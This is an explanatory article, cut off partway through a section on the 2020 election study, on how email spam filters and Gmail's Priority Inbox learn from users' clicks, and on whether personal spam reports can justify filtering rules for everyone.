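# Learning from personal feedback such as spam labels, and whether it extends to what a whole population wants

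## What a click on "report spam" tells a machine

Learning from personal feedback means training software on individual users' reactions to individual items. When someone marks an email as spam, hides a video or rates a chatbot's answer, the company running the service uses that reaction to decide what to show next, to that person and often to others. The technique works well for email. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, reported that Gmail stops more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware (Google's own figure) and called users' reports key to the filtering. It is much less clear whether the same reactions can support a rule for everybody, such as what an email provider should refuse to deliver to anyone. Spam is the simplest place to study that problem because the user has one button and the filter has two possible answers.

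*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) defines spam as unwanted communication that a sender tries to deliver indiscriminately, despite measures to stop it. A spam filter is an automated technique for identifying spam and preventing its delivery. Cormack concedes that the definition of spam is hard to formalize because it depends on what the sender intends and what the recipient wants.

### How a filter learns from labels

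Early spam filters used rules that people wrote by hand, such as blocking any message that contained a certain phrase. Spammers reworded their messages, so people had to keep updating the rules. In 1998, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues proposed in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* that a program could learn from examples to tell junk from legitimate mail. They gave the program a collection of messages, each with a label, meaning a recorded verdict of "junk" or "legitimate".

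The program breaks each message into features, which are facts it can check mechanically. Most were single words. The researchers added about 35 phrases, such as "FREE!", and about 20 facts of other kinds: whether the sender's address ended in .edu, whether the message arrived at night, how much of the subject line consisted of symbols. The program kept the 500 features that best separated the two classes and counted how often each occurred in junk and in legitimate mail. For a new message, Bayes' theorem turns those counts into odds:

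odds of junk = (junk ÷ legitimate in past mail) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is a feature's frequency in junk divided by its frequency in legitimate mail, and it serves as that feature's weight. Multiplying the weights assumes that features occur independently within each class. This assumption is false for English, where "free" and "money" often appear together, which is why the method is called naive Bayes.

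For example, suppose half of a user's past mail was junk, so the starting odds that a new message is junk are 1 to 1. The message contains "FREE!", which is 20 times as common in junk as in other mail, and it arrived at night, which is 3 times as common in junk. Multiplying these gives odds of 60 to 1, a probability of about 98.4 percent.

The filter then compares this score with a threshold. It can err by blocking wanted mail (a false positive) or by letting unwanted mail through (a false negative), and raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Sahami and colleagues set theirs at 99.9 percent, so the message above would reach the inbox. If losing a wanted message does harm L and seeing a junk message does harm J, blocking does less expected harm only when the probability of junk exceeds L ÷ (L + J). A threshold of 99.9 percent therefore suits a reader who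 minds one lost message as much as 999 pieces of junk. Labels don't supply that ratio, however many the filter collects, so somebody has to choose it. Unless the filter lets each user move the threshold, that choice applies to every user.

To test the filter in realistic use, the researchers trained it on 2,593 messages from one person's previous year and ran it on all 222 that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of the 177 wanted ones. One of the three was junk mail that someone had forwarded with a comment, and the other two were stories from a news service the user subscribed to. The researchers considered none of them a serious loss. One person's week is weak evidence about error rates, but it shows that the method needs a record of someone's past verdicts and new messages to check its predictions against.

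### Explicit feedback, implicit feedback and silence

A program can learn what a user wants from explicit or implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives deliberately, by pressing a button or rating an item. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as opening a message, deleting it unread or watching a video to the end. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful but much harder to interpret. A purchase may be a gift, and as *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out, a person who never interacted with an item may never have come across it.

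The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback has also blurred. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok). They found that some deliberately skipped videos, including ones they would normally enjoy, to steer their feeds. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback. A log of skipped videos doesn't show whether a user was steering the feed or was just bored.

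A further difficulty with email is that most recipients of most messages press nothing. *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 account of Gmail's defences by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that the filter relied heavily on users' reports, yet many users reported rarely or never. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam mark it, and the engineers count unmarked mail as good, most copies enter the training data as examples of good mail. To limit the damage, Google used rules of thumb to choose its training messages, along with learning methods that need few labels. Engineers who treat silence as approval are making an assumption, and the silent users are usually unaware of it.

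### One button, several meanings

Imagine five people who receive the same newsletter, a weekly sheet of betting tips from a bookmaker.

| Recipient | Situation | Reports it as spam? | Wants the next issue? | Wants it blocked for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Signed up, reads every issue, loses more than she can afford | No | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Signed up, forgot, finds it dull | Yes | No | No |
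| Ines | Never signed up; the bookmaker bought her address | Yes | No | No, but senders should have to ask first |
| Paul | Thinks nobody should get gambling promotions by email | Yes | No | Yes |
| Greta | Signed up, reads it in a program that reports nothing to her provider | No | Yes | No |

The provider gets identical clicks from Omar, Ines and Paul. Omar means that he does not want the message, Ines means that the sender is abusive, and Paul means that nobody should receive such a message.

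Many email systems then remove any chance of telling them apart. *Complaint Feedback Loop Operational Recommendations* (Falk, 2011) describes how providers pass complaints back to senders. Each press of the button produces a boilerplate report with a copy of the message, and no human reviews it on the way. A commercial sender should treat the report much like a request to unsubscribe. That is the right response to Omar. It spares Ines further issues but doesn't stop the trade in addresses, and it does nothing about what Paul objects to.

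Some clicks don't reflect the user's opinion of the message. Falk mentions people who hit the wrong button or mark a whole mailbox by mistake, and gives the example of a customer who reports the airline tickets he has just bought. In that case, it makes sense to ignore the report and send the rest of his tickets.

Providers and senders disagree about what the button is for. Falk counts any message the recipient complains about as spam, and Taylor and colleagues count any message the user does not want. Hover, an email provider, tells customers not to mark marketing mail as spam if it has an unsubscribe link. In *Ask a nerd*, written for the newsletter service Buttondown, Farley (2026) recommends reporting only hostile senders and unsubscribing from the rest. Google's *Report spam in Gmail* advises users to report messages with a forged sender address as spam too, so a click can also indicate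 fraud.

So whether Omar made a mistake depends on whose definition applies. By Google's, he is right by default, since he does not want the newsletter. The Text Retrieval Conference, a research evaluation programme, defined spam for its test collections as mail from a sender with no current relationship to the recipient, which makes Omar's click an error. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) cites error rates of 3 to 7 percent when people classify messages, against less than 0.5 percent for a good filter that has accurate labels to learn from. The 7 percent figure comes from web volunteers who judged old mail from the company Enron, addressed to other people, so they could hardly report what they themselves wanted and were guessing at a category. The human errors counted in such studies therefore include both carelessness and cases where people answered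 a different question from the one the researchers had in mind.

A report can include more information than a click does. The standard format for complaints already had separate codes for abuse and fraud when *Email Feedback Report Type Value* (Li and Leiba, 2011) added one for mail that a filter had wrongly marked as spam. In the paper's example, Joe, a pharmaceuticals salesman, rescues a message about discount medicines with the comment "I sell pharmaceuticals, so this is not spam for me." A click alone leaves out "for me," which limits the judgment to Joe himself.

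### Four things that "generalise" can mean

Generalising from feedback means applying it beyond the item that prompted it. The word covers four different steps, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

The shortest inference is from a user's past messages to the same user's next one. Omar reports this week's tips, and the filter predicts that he will not want next week's. Sahami and colleagues tested a personal model, which is trained on a single user's feedback and applied only to that user, so it needs only this inference. Such a model can still fail. If the bookmaker also sends Omar a notice that his winnings are on their way, a filter that has learned to block the sender will hide a message he badly wants. But Omar is the authority on whether the prediction was right, and he can correct it.

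A provider goes further when it uses the clicks of Omar, Ines and Paul to decide what happens to Greta's copy. It does this with a shared model, which learns from everyone's feedback and gives the same output for every user. Gmail's early filter kept a running count of spam and good mail from each source, using both automatic verdicts and users' clicks, and immediately labelled messages from sources with a very low reputation as spam. According to Ask Leo!'s *What Happens When I Mark Something as Spam?*, a provider may apply a click only to the person who made it, pool all clicks in one database for everyone, or mix the two. The site's author suspects that most mix them, though providers keep the details secret to frustrate spammers.

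Other people's spam reports are a sound guide for a recipient who would have judged the message the same way. Cormack finds broad agreement about most messages, with significant disagreement on perhaps as many as 3 percent. Most people would agree that a forged bank warning is spam, so strangers' clicks on it help Greta. The betting newsletter is gray mail, which some recipients reasonably call spam and others reasonably want. Blocking it because of three clicks out of five would take away something Greta reads every week. Li and Leiba warn operators that one user's report may or may not apply to others.

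Suppose the newsletter has 100,000 subscribers and somebody wants to know how many would rather not get it. The answer is a proportion that describes a population-level preference, meaning how wants are distributed across a group. It does not reveal what Greta in particular wants. If the five recipients were a random sample, three out of five would give an estimate of 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 95 percent. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but the people who click would still not be a random sample. Li and colleagues note from earlier research that only a small share of users give explicit feedback, so that feedback skews towards more expressive users. Clicks may overstate dislike, because annoyed people are more likely to report than contented ones, or understate it, because many people who are tired of a newsletter just delete it. A provider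 cannot tell which from the clicks alone and would have to ask some of the people who never click.

The fourth step goes from what people want for themselves to a rule for all of them, and even knowing exactly what each person wants would not complete it. A preference here is what a person wants for himself or herself, while a collective norm is a rule that members of a group think should apply to all of them, whatever each would like personally. Ruth wants the next issue but would also like her provider to block it for everyone, herself included, because she knows what it does to her. Omar doesn't want the newsletter but would be annoyed to learn that his click had stopped anyone else from getting it. Three of the five people don't want the newsletter, but three of the five also oppose blocking it for everyone. The clicks happen to match the first count.

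Real mail has cases of this kind. Cormack observes that some messages, such as those selling illegal goods, may be "wanted by specific individuals, but classed as unwanted by society at large". A filter that served only each recipient's wishes would deliver them. A norm does not reduce to these clicks, though philosophers dispute whether it might reduce to more considered preferences.

The provider also needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning the five opinions into one decision. If a majority of clicks decides, the provider blocks the newsletter. If blocking requires unanimity, it delivers the newsletter. If one complaint is enough, it blocks the newsletter and a great deal of other mail. The five opinions are the same in all three cases. (With three or more options, majority voting can even contradict itself.) Google's *So much time, so little spam*, an older page about Gmail,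 says the community "votes with their clicks". This overstates how much a click resembles a vote. Voters all answer the same question and know that they are deciding something for other people, whereas Omar thought he was tidying his inbox.

### Why an inbox can tolerate disagreement

As long as a click affects only the inbox it came from, none of this needs settling. The provider can deliver the newsletter to Ruth and Greta and hide it from the other three without the five having to agree. If the filter makes a mistake, it affects the person best placed to notice it.

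A decision for everyone also affects people who gave no feedback. Ask Leo! explains that some services block certain mail outright, so that it appears in neither the inbox nor the spam folder. Greta would lose the newsletter without having been asked, and so would anyone who signs up next month. The decision would also affect the bookmaker, and it may affect other businesses that send from the same internet address, since Gmail's early filter kept reputations for addresses. People who gave no feedback often benefit, since most people have never reported a phishing message and are glad that somebody else did. The problem arises only with mail that people disagree about, because the provider is then choosing for people whose views it does not know.

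Clicks also provide little evidence for reversing such a choice. Taylor and colleagues noticed that many users rarely check their spam folder, so wrongly blocked mail gets few "not spam" reports. Mail that a provider rejects before delivery gets none. Once the newsletter stops arriving, Greta has nothing to click on, so the record will still show three complaints and no objections.

Pooling spam reports also gives people a reason to lie. A spammer gains little from a fake report that changes one inbox, but he can profit by marking his own messages "not spam" when reports change what millions receive. Li and Leiba expected this attack, and Falk describes senders who might open bogus accounts to offset their complaint rates. A provider that pools reports therefore has to judge which ones to believe, so it gives some users' reports more weight than others'.

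## Email filters that add a personal model to a shared one

An email provider can train a shared filter on everyone's labels and then add a personal model, often a very small one, that adjusts the shared filter's answer for a single recipient. Researchers at Microsoft, Yahoo and Google published three versions of this design between 2008 and 2010. Their tests are old, but they used a large number of recipients' judgments of their own real mail, which people outside such companies seldom have access to.

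### Mail without a correct label

Work on these filters began with gray mail such as the betting newsletter. Yih, McCann and Kołcz, in *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007), cite an estimate that two-thirds of email users like getting unsolicited offers from companies they have already dealt with, while one-third consider such offers spam. Political campaign mail, a recurring source of complaints about Gmail, divides recipients in the same way. Somebody who tires of a newsletter may also start reporting it as spam instead of unsubscribing, and some companies keep sending after a customer has unsubscribed.

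Yih and colleagues tested whether a filter's own uncertainty could identify gray mail, using 418 Hotmail messages that they had sorted by hand, 163 of them gray. A spam probability near 50 percent was a poor indicator, and the researchers suspected that many such messages were ordinary spam that the filter had failed to recognize. Looking for near-identical messages that different recipients had labelled differently worked better. *Shades of Gray*, a later study, instead applies the term to messages that automated filters cannot place. But a filter can give the betting newsletter a high spam probability and still be wrong for Ruth and Greta.

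Yih and colleagues then trained a second filter on gray mail alone and sent suspected gray messages to it. This cut missed spam by roughly 2 to 6 percent at low false-positive rates. A small gain is unsurprising, since the second filter still classified each message the same way for every recipient.

### The limit on any shared filter

The Microsoft group's next paper, *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (Chang, Yih and McCann, 2008), measured how much harm this does. It used data from a programme in which Hotmail polled more than 200,000 volunteers a day. At most once a day, each volunteer received a copy of a randomly chosen message from their own incoming mail and marked it good or spam. The selection included messages on their way to the junk folder or to deletion, so the labels cover mail that users never get to report, but not mail that Hotmail blocked on arrival because it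 came from known spammers.

In April and May 2007 the volunteers labelled 2,672,222 messages, 58.1 percent of them as spam. The researchers grouped near-identical messages into campaigns and kept the campaigns with at least five labelled copies, which held 848,153 messages, or 31.7 percent of the total. Of these messages, 28.6 percent belonged to campaigns that every recipient labelled spam, 4.6 percent to campaigns that every recipient labelled good, and 66.8 percent to campaigns on which recipients disagreed.

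Some of that division must come from people pressing the wrong button. If all of it is real disagreement, 21.2 percent of the mail was gray. Counting only campaigns that between 20 and 80 percent of recipients called spam gives 8.1 percent. Chang and colleagues think the true share could be higher, because their sample was too sparse to reveal small campaigns.

A shared filter makes the fewest errors when it follows the majority of recipients in each campaign. If 3 of 20 recipients call a message spam, the filter should deliver all 20 copies and accept three errors. Chang and colleagues counted these unavoidable errors and found 23,749 wanted messages blocked and 17,319 spam messages delivered. On their figures, the best possible shared filter would misjudge 1.54 percent of all mail.

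That number may be wrong. The two kinds of error add up to 41,068, which is also the paper's figure for the number of campaigns, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. The total is also slightly too low to fit the paper's other results. Campaigns with between 20 and 80 percent spam labels held about 215,000 messages, and the majority verdict in each is wrong for at least a fifth of the recipients, which alone makes about 43,000 errors. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of about 178,000, so the real limit is between 1.6 and 6.7 percent of the mail, counting only disagreements within the detected campaigns. Even the low end is more than three times the error rate that Cormack and Kołcz cite for a good filter, though the two figures come from different mail.

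Chang and colleagues tested the effect of treating minority labels as noise and correcting them. They trained a filter on 184,337 campaign messages and tested it on 50,841 later ones, overwriting minority labels with the majority verdict in the training data, the test data, both or neither. Overwriting labels in the training data barely helped. Overwriting them only in the test data made the results look much better, but only because the test no longer counted some recipients' disagreement with the filter, which had not changed. Any benchmark that allows one correct label per message has the same flaw. The researchers rejected the approach as unfair to the users it overrules.

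### A threshold for each person

Their alternative was to keep the shared model of a message's content and add one number for each user, the share of that person's mail that is spam. With few labels a raw share is unreliable, so they smoothed it:

smoothed spam ratio = (user's spam messages + s × P) ÷ (all the user's messages + s)

P is the share of spam in everybody's mail, and s sets how much weight P gets. The researchers used s = 1, which is like starting each user with one imaginary message of average spamminess. A user without labels gets exactly P, and P counts for less as the user labels more messages.

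The filter then combines the two models by multiplying odds:

final odds of spam = content odds × (user's odds ÷ average odds)

The average odds come from P, and dividing by them keeps the filter from counting the general level of spam twice. The second factor is the same for all of a user's messages, so multiplying by it has the same effect as moving that user's threshold. Suppose 60 percent of all mail is spam, which makes the average odds 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that the filter blocks a message when the final probability of spam exceeds 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. The results below use invented labels for three readers of the betting newsletter.

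| Recipient | Labels given | Smoothed spam ratio | User's odds ÷ average odds | Content score needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 9 spam, 0 good | 96% | 16 | 36% |
| Greta | None | 60% | 1 | 90% |
| Ruth | 3 spam, 6 good | 36% | 0.375 | 96% |

If the content model gives the newsletter an 80 percent chance of being spam, Omar's copy goes to the junk folder while Greta and Ruth receive theirs, so all three get what they want from the same content score.

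The personal model is crude. It does not record what Omar dislikes, so his low threshold would also filter out a reminder from his dentist if its wording scored 40 percent. The ratio also depends on how much junk a person receives. Someone whose address has leaked to hundreds of spammers will have a high ratio whatever his tastes, and some of the improvement the researchers measured may come from such differences.

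Chang and colleagues ran their main test on mail from "mixed senders", internet addresses that had sent at least five messages, between 20 and 80 percent of them spam. This mail was a practical stand-in for gray mail, because a live filter cannot wait to see whether recipients disagree about a message. The test set held 1,875,321 messages to 197,183 people. When the filter was allowed to block 10 percent of wanted messages, the content model alone caught 38.2 percent of the spam, and adding the personal thresholds raised this to 60.8 percent. Losing one wanted message in ten would be unacceptable in a real inbox, so these figures are useful for comparing the two models on difficult mail but don't show Hotmail's ordinary error rate.

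The test also assumed that users label everything they receive. Most people at best report junk occasionally, so the researchers simulated that too. They split the recipients into two halves, trained the content model on the full labels of one half, and for the other half revealed only a random share of the spam the filter had missed. They estimated how much spam each of these users received by adding the user's reports to the number of messages the filter had blocked, after reducing that number to account for false positives. When users reported a fifth of the missed spam, the share of spam caught rose from 0.37 to 0.43. Adding a guess about the unreported spam improved results only when reports were scarce, and made them worse when there were many.

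A rise of six points from so little feedback is encouraging, but in the simulation every missed message was equally likely to be reported. Real reporting is much more uneven. If a fifth of missed spam gets reported because a fifth of users report all of it, those users get most of the benefit. Everyone else's personal model would be based on what the filter had already blocked, with hardly any feedback from the user.

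### Storing a weight for every word and every user

A single number per person cannot record that Ruth likes betting tips but hates recipe mail. That takes a separate weight for each combination of user and word. Yahoo's researchers worked with about 400,000 users and 40 million distinct words, including spammers' misspellings, which makes about 16 trillion possible weights.

Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009), in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, report that the number of labels per user roughly follows a power law, with a few people labeling a great deal and most labeling little or nothing. A filter trained only on a user's own labels would be excellent for people who label a lot but close to useless for everyone else. The researchers therefore trained a shared set of word weights and a personal set for each user at the same time, and scored each message by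 adding the two.

The filter uses the hashing trick to fit all of this into memory. A hash function is a fixed rule that turns any string of characters into a number within a chosen range. The filter keeps a table with one weight for each number in that range, and needs no dictionary. For each word in a message, it looks up two weights, one for the word itself and one for the word joined to the recipient's user name. It then adds up all the weights.

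In the researchers' example, a user called "barney" likes messages that contain the word "viagra", but most users do not. Training gives "viagra" a weight that counts towards spam and "BARNEY_viagra" a weight that counts against it. If the weights were +3 and −4, the word would add 3 to the spam score of anyone else's message and subtract 1 from the score of Barney's. His own filter can therefore reflect his unusual taste without the majority's preference overriding it.

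Because the table has far fewer slots than there are combinations, unrelated strings end up sharing slots. A second hash function gives every string a plus or minus sign, so that the effects of these collisions average out to zero. They still add some random error to each score. Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, derive how large the interference from other users' weights tends to be:

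standard deviation of the interference = ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ ÷ √m

Here m is the number of slots, ‖w‖ is the overall size of the other users' weights and ‖x‖ is the overall size of the message's word counts. A table four times as large therefore halves the typical error. The training helps as well, because it takes place after the hashing. A slot whose strings point in opposite directions ends up with a small weight, and the other words in the message decide. (The first published version of the paper included a false theorem about how well hashing preserves distances. The researchers later corrected it, and the spam results do not depend on it.)

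### What happened to users with few labels

The same Yahoo group tried the method on 3.2 million real emails that 433,167 users had labelled over 14 days, training on the first ten days and testing on the last four. They set the filter's threshold to block 1 percent of wanted mail, a far more realistic level than Hotmail's 10 percent. With a table of about 4 million slots, adding the personal weights let through 30 percent less spam than the shared filter alone. Their data agreement did not allow the researchers to publish absolute error rates, so a 30 percent cut could mean missed spam fell from 10 percent to 7 or from 2 percent to 1.4.

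An average like this could hide worse results for people who label little behind better results for people who label a lot. Weinberger and colleagues therefore grouped users by how many of their labels were used in training. The most active labellers saw up to 65 percent less spam. Users with no training labels still saw almost 20 percent less, even though their personal weights were untrained and could only add noise.

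The researchers attribute the gain to the personal weights absorbing individual preferences that would otherwise affect the shared ones. Each label changes both the weight for the plain word and the weight for the word with the user's name attached. The plain weight grows when users agree about a word, because their labels push it in the same direction. When they disagree, their labels push it in opposite directions, and each person's view is recorded mainly in their personal weight. If Paul reports every gambling promotion as spam and Ruth marks every one as not spam, their labels largely cancel out in the shared model, which then serves a newcomer better than a filter dominated by whichever of them labeled more email. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately from the overall result.

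The gain also depended on having enough memory. Attenberg and colleagues found that in small tables, the most active users seemed to benefit at the expense of those with few labels. Collisions with other people's weights added noise to messages that had no useful personal weights. The loss disappeared as the table grew. Using a small table to save memory would have shifted errors onto the users who labeled the least, and the average might not have revealed it.

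However, this evidence leaves out people who never label their mail, who are probably a large group. Every message in the test carried a label from its recipient, so even the users with no training labels must have labelled something during the last four days. If the tastes of people who never label resemble those of occasional labellers, the 20 percent gain should extend to them, but a study that relies on labels cannot show whether it does.

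### False labels

Li and Leiba expected spammers to send false reports, and Attenberg and colleagues tested whether personal weights would limit the damage. They took 75,419 labelled emails from a public collection and replaced the labels of some randomly chosen recipients with random ones. These "malicious" users made up zero, 20 or 40 percent of recipients in separate runs. The random labels harmed both the shared filter and the one with personal weights, and both needed more table slots to recover. With a large enough table, the filter with personal weights clearly did better.

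These labels were synthetic, and real spammers do not label at random. The researchers argue that random labels are the harder case, because a personal model could learn a consistent liar's habits and reverse them. That is true for the liar's own inbox, but it leaves open what happens when a spammer uses many accounts to change what other people receive. Each false label also changes the shared weights, and this spammer's labels all push them in the same direction.

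Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of users' spam verdicts at a large web mail provider. They found that bots were using accounts spammers had taken over to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which kept the spammers' internet addresses in good standing for longer. By looking for groups of accounts that voted alike, the researchers identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false-positive rate of 0.17 percent. Stolen accounts used to belong to ordinary people, so a provider cannot protect itself just by distrusting new users.

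Bulk mailers can also cite "not spam" votes to defend themselves publicly. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft had sued a bulk mailer over messages that phony accounts had marked "not spam" in Hotmail. An associate of the mailer replied that the messages were not spam, since many users had moved them out of the junk folder.

### Gmail's Priority Inbox

Gmail's Priority Inbox separates important mail from the rest. In *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (2010), Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater explain that users disagree about what is important, so the ranking needs more personalisation than spam filtering does. They also wanted the feature to work without asking users for labels, so it learned mostly from implicit feedback.

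The model predicts the probability that a user will act on a message, for example by opening it or replying, within a set period of days after delivery. It treats a message as unimportant if the user had a chance to see it and did nothing, but if the user wasn't around to see it, the message isn't used for training. This handles a lack of response more carefully than Gmail's early spam filter did. Actions after the set period produce no training data, however, so the model still misses people who are slow to deal with their mail.

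The prediction adds a shared score and a personal one:

score = (f₁g₁ + … + fₙgₙ) + (f₁w₁ + … + fₙ₊ₖwₙ₊ₖ)

probability of action = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Each f is a feature of the message, such as a word in its subject line or the share of the sender's past mail that the user has read. The g's are weights shared by all users, and the w's are the user's own. The k extra features exist only in the personal model. Gmail holds the shared weights fixed while it updates a user's personal weights, so the personal weights capture only how that user differs from the general pattern. Engineers have since used similar sums in Community Notes, the fact-checking notes on X, and in reward models that score chatbot answers for a particular user.

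In an example with invented weights, Ruth's betting newsletter has three features, each with the value 1. It is a mass mailing (shared weight −2), its subject contains a word that often leads to action (+0.5), and it comes from a sender Ruth always opens, a feature only her personal model includes. The shared score is −1.5, which alone would mean an 18 percent chance of action. Ruth's personal weights are +0.3 for mass mailings, zero for the subject word and +2.2 for the sender, a total of 2.5. Adding the two scores gives 1, or a 73 percent chance. Omar never opens such newsletters and has a personal total of −1, so for him the same newsletter scores −2.5, or an 8 percent chance.

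If Ruth sees the issue and ignores it, the outcome is 0. The model predicted 0.73, so the error is −0.73. The update subtracts a small tolerance, say 0.1, from the size of the error and divides the result by the number of features plus an allowance for doubt about the label, here 3 + 1. Each of Ruth's three weights falls by about 0.16, which lowers the prediction for the next similar issue from 73 to 63 percent. If she had corrected Gmail by hand, the allowance would have been smaller and the weights would have changed more.

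Each user also has a threshold that decides which scores count as important. Google's engineers found that people varied widely in how much mail they wanted marked as important, and that their behaviour did not predict it. When a user keeps correcting the feature in the same direction, Gmail immediately shifts that user's threshold. Ruth and Omar can therefore have different thresholds if they make such corrections, whereas Sahami and colleagues had to set theirs by assumption.

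Aberdeen and colleagues tested three versions of the model on 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand. The shared model got 45 percent of them wrong. Adding personal weights reduced the error rate to 38 percent, and then adding personal thresholds reduced it to 31 percent. The threshold is a single number per person, but it removed as many errors as all of that person's weights, at least when added after them.

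The sample is biased because people mostly correct messages that Gmail got wrong, so the 31 percent error rate does not apply to all mail. If Gmail was already using personal models when people made their corrections, the sample contains too many of those models' mistakes, and personalisation may have helped more than the figures suggest. The sample also leaves out users who never correct anything.

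On a more ordinary group of messages, the model correctly predicted whether the user would act about 80 percent of the time. That measure has a different fault, since people read plenty of mail that they would not call important. They even open spam on purpose. *Shades of Gray* cites a 2010 survey in which 57 percent of people who had opened spam said they did so because they weren't sure what it was, so a model that learns from opened messages learns partly from doubt and curiosity. Google also compared its employees and found that about 2,000 who used Priority Inbox spent 6 percent less time reading mail than others with similar volumes, and 13 percent less time reading unimportant mail. Time saved is closer to the feature's purpose, although people who like a tidy inbox may have been more likely to use it.

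### Filtering in 2025 and 2026

Neither the Hotmail nor the Yahoo researchers reported that their company had put the method into its live filter, so their experiments don't show how Yahoo Mail or Outlook.com, Hotmail's successor, filters messages today. Google has said more about Gmail, but it has published claims about the filter, not formulas. Google (2015) announced that the spam filter could reflect individual preferences, for example when one person loathes a weekly newsletter that another loves. Seven years later, Kumaran still described further personalisation as something Gmail would explore. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge how much spam filtering today depends on the individual user.

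According to Google's help page as of August 2026, reporting a message may send later mail from the same sender to that user's spam folder. Google also receives a copy, which it may analyse to protect users generally, so a report can help both that user and others. Unsubscribing has a more certain effect on the user's own mail, because anything the sender mails afterwards goes straight to spam.

The shared part of a filter can now include a language model. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) describes one trained on phishing, malware and spam, and credits it with blocking 20 percent more spam than before and reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. These are the company's own figures, given without a baseline. A model that processes the text of a reported message could in principle distinguish a forged bank warning from a dull newsletter better than a count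 of complaints can, but it could not tell from the text whether Omar had signed up for the newsletter.

The more visible change is in ranking. In January 2026, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* introduced AI Inbox, initially for a group of testers, which picks out to-dos and the people who matter most to each user. It identifies these people by how often the user emails them, whether they are in the contact list and what relationships it can infer from message text. Priority Inbox already used the first kind of signal. Inferring relationships from text could help people who have never corrected anything, but it still relies on implicit feedback, which is ambiguous. For example, a tenant in a dispute with her landlord may write to him every day without wanting him at the top of her inbox. Google's announcement gives no error rates. Gmail's product head, Blake Barnes, told Fortune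 (2026) that when it comes to the ideal email assistant, "everyone has a different version of what that means to them."

Greta reads her mail in a program that reports no feedback, so any of the three published designs would handle her mail in much the same way. She would get the shared model's answer until she gave some feedback of her own. That is a good starting point for predicting what she wants, because a filter that used only her own labels would have no data yet. A few corrections from her would begin to override the predictions based on other people's clicks.

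These experiments use those clicks only to help predict a user's own verdict. The researchers scored each spam prediction against what the recipient said about the message, and each ranking against what the user did with the message or how the user marked it. Paul's reports improve such a filter to the extent that they help it predict the verdicts of Paul and people who share his tastes. His view that nobody should receive gambling promotions cannot improve the filter's score, and if the filter acted on that view, every promotion it withheld from a willing reader would count as an error.

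## Political email in Gmail

Campaign emails are gray mail, like the betting newsletter, but filtering them affects more than the reader's convenience. A campaign may lose donations and votes if its appeals go to the spam folder, and other users' spam reports can help send them there. Several American candidates complained about this during the 2020 election, and Republicans have since taken complaints against Google to regulators and the courts. Google says it applies the same filter to every sender.

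The Markup (2020) found that Gmail kept most political email out of the primary inbox. The publication signed up for email from politicians across the political spectrum, and Gmail put 40 percent of it in the spam folder and 50 percent under the "promotions" tab. Only about 11 percent reached the primary inbox.

### The 2020 election study

The best-known evidence that spam filters treat the parties differently is *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), by Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, computer scientists at North Carolina State University. They created 102 new accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They subscribed them to emails from 2 presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates and collected 318,108 emails between July and November 2020. They left 22 accounts on each service untouched, so the filter had no feedback from the account's owner.

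In the untouched accounts, Gmail marked 67.6 percent of Republican mail and 8.2 percent of Democratic mail as spam. The other two services marked a larger share of Democratic mail. Outlook marked 95.8 percent of Democratic mail and 75.4 percent of Republican mail, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic mail. Accounts on the same service got similar results regardless of the age, gender or ethnicity the researchers had given the fictional owner, so new Gmail users in 2020 started with much the same default filtering.

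Differences in how the parties write emails could explain the gap, so the researchers also compared similar emails using propensity score matching. A model estimated how likely each email was to come from one party, given features such as its length, readability, capital letters and number of links. The researchers then paired Republican and Democratic emails with nearly equal estimates and discarded the rest. In separate comparisons, they matched emails on topic words instead. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison.

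Two emails with similar text can come from senders with very different habits. The matching did not account for whether a campaign had bought its address list or how many recipients had complained about it. Iqbal and colleagues considered the servers that sent the mail, but left them out because they thought filters were unlikely to penalize large marketing firms. In a press report reproduced by Election Law Blog, Google similarly objected that the study did not account for which candidates had used the recommended tools for bulk mail. Google also called the sample small and the data old. The objection about bulk mail tools is the strongest, because the accounts on each service agreed so closely that a larger sample would not have changed much.

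Iqbal and colleagues saw no reason to think that the providers had set out to influence voters. They suggested that the filters may have learned from some voters who marked campaign emails as spam, and then applied what they learned to other voters' email. They could not test this because they had no record of what other Gmail users reported. According to Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, Iqbal and colleagues later criticized the Republican National Committee (RNC) for misreading their work.

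### Whether one user can override the default

The researchers used the remaining 12 accounts on each service to test how much a user's own feedback changes the filter. In four accounts, they opened every campaign email daily. In another four, they moved everything in the inbox to the spam folder every five days, and in the last four, they moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox. They repeated each kind of move five times, starting in mid-September.

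Opening the mail made almost no difference. The other two actions changed Gmail's behaviour a great deal.

| What the Gmail accounts did | Republican mail marked as spam | Democratic mail marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.6% | 8.2% |
| Moved all inbox mail to spam | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Moved all spam to the inbox | 5.34% | 0% |

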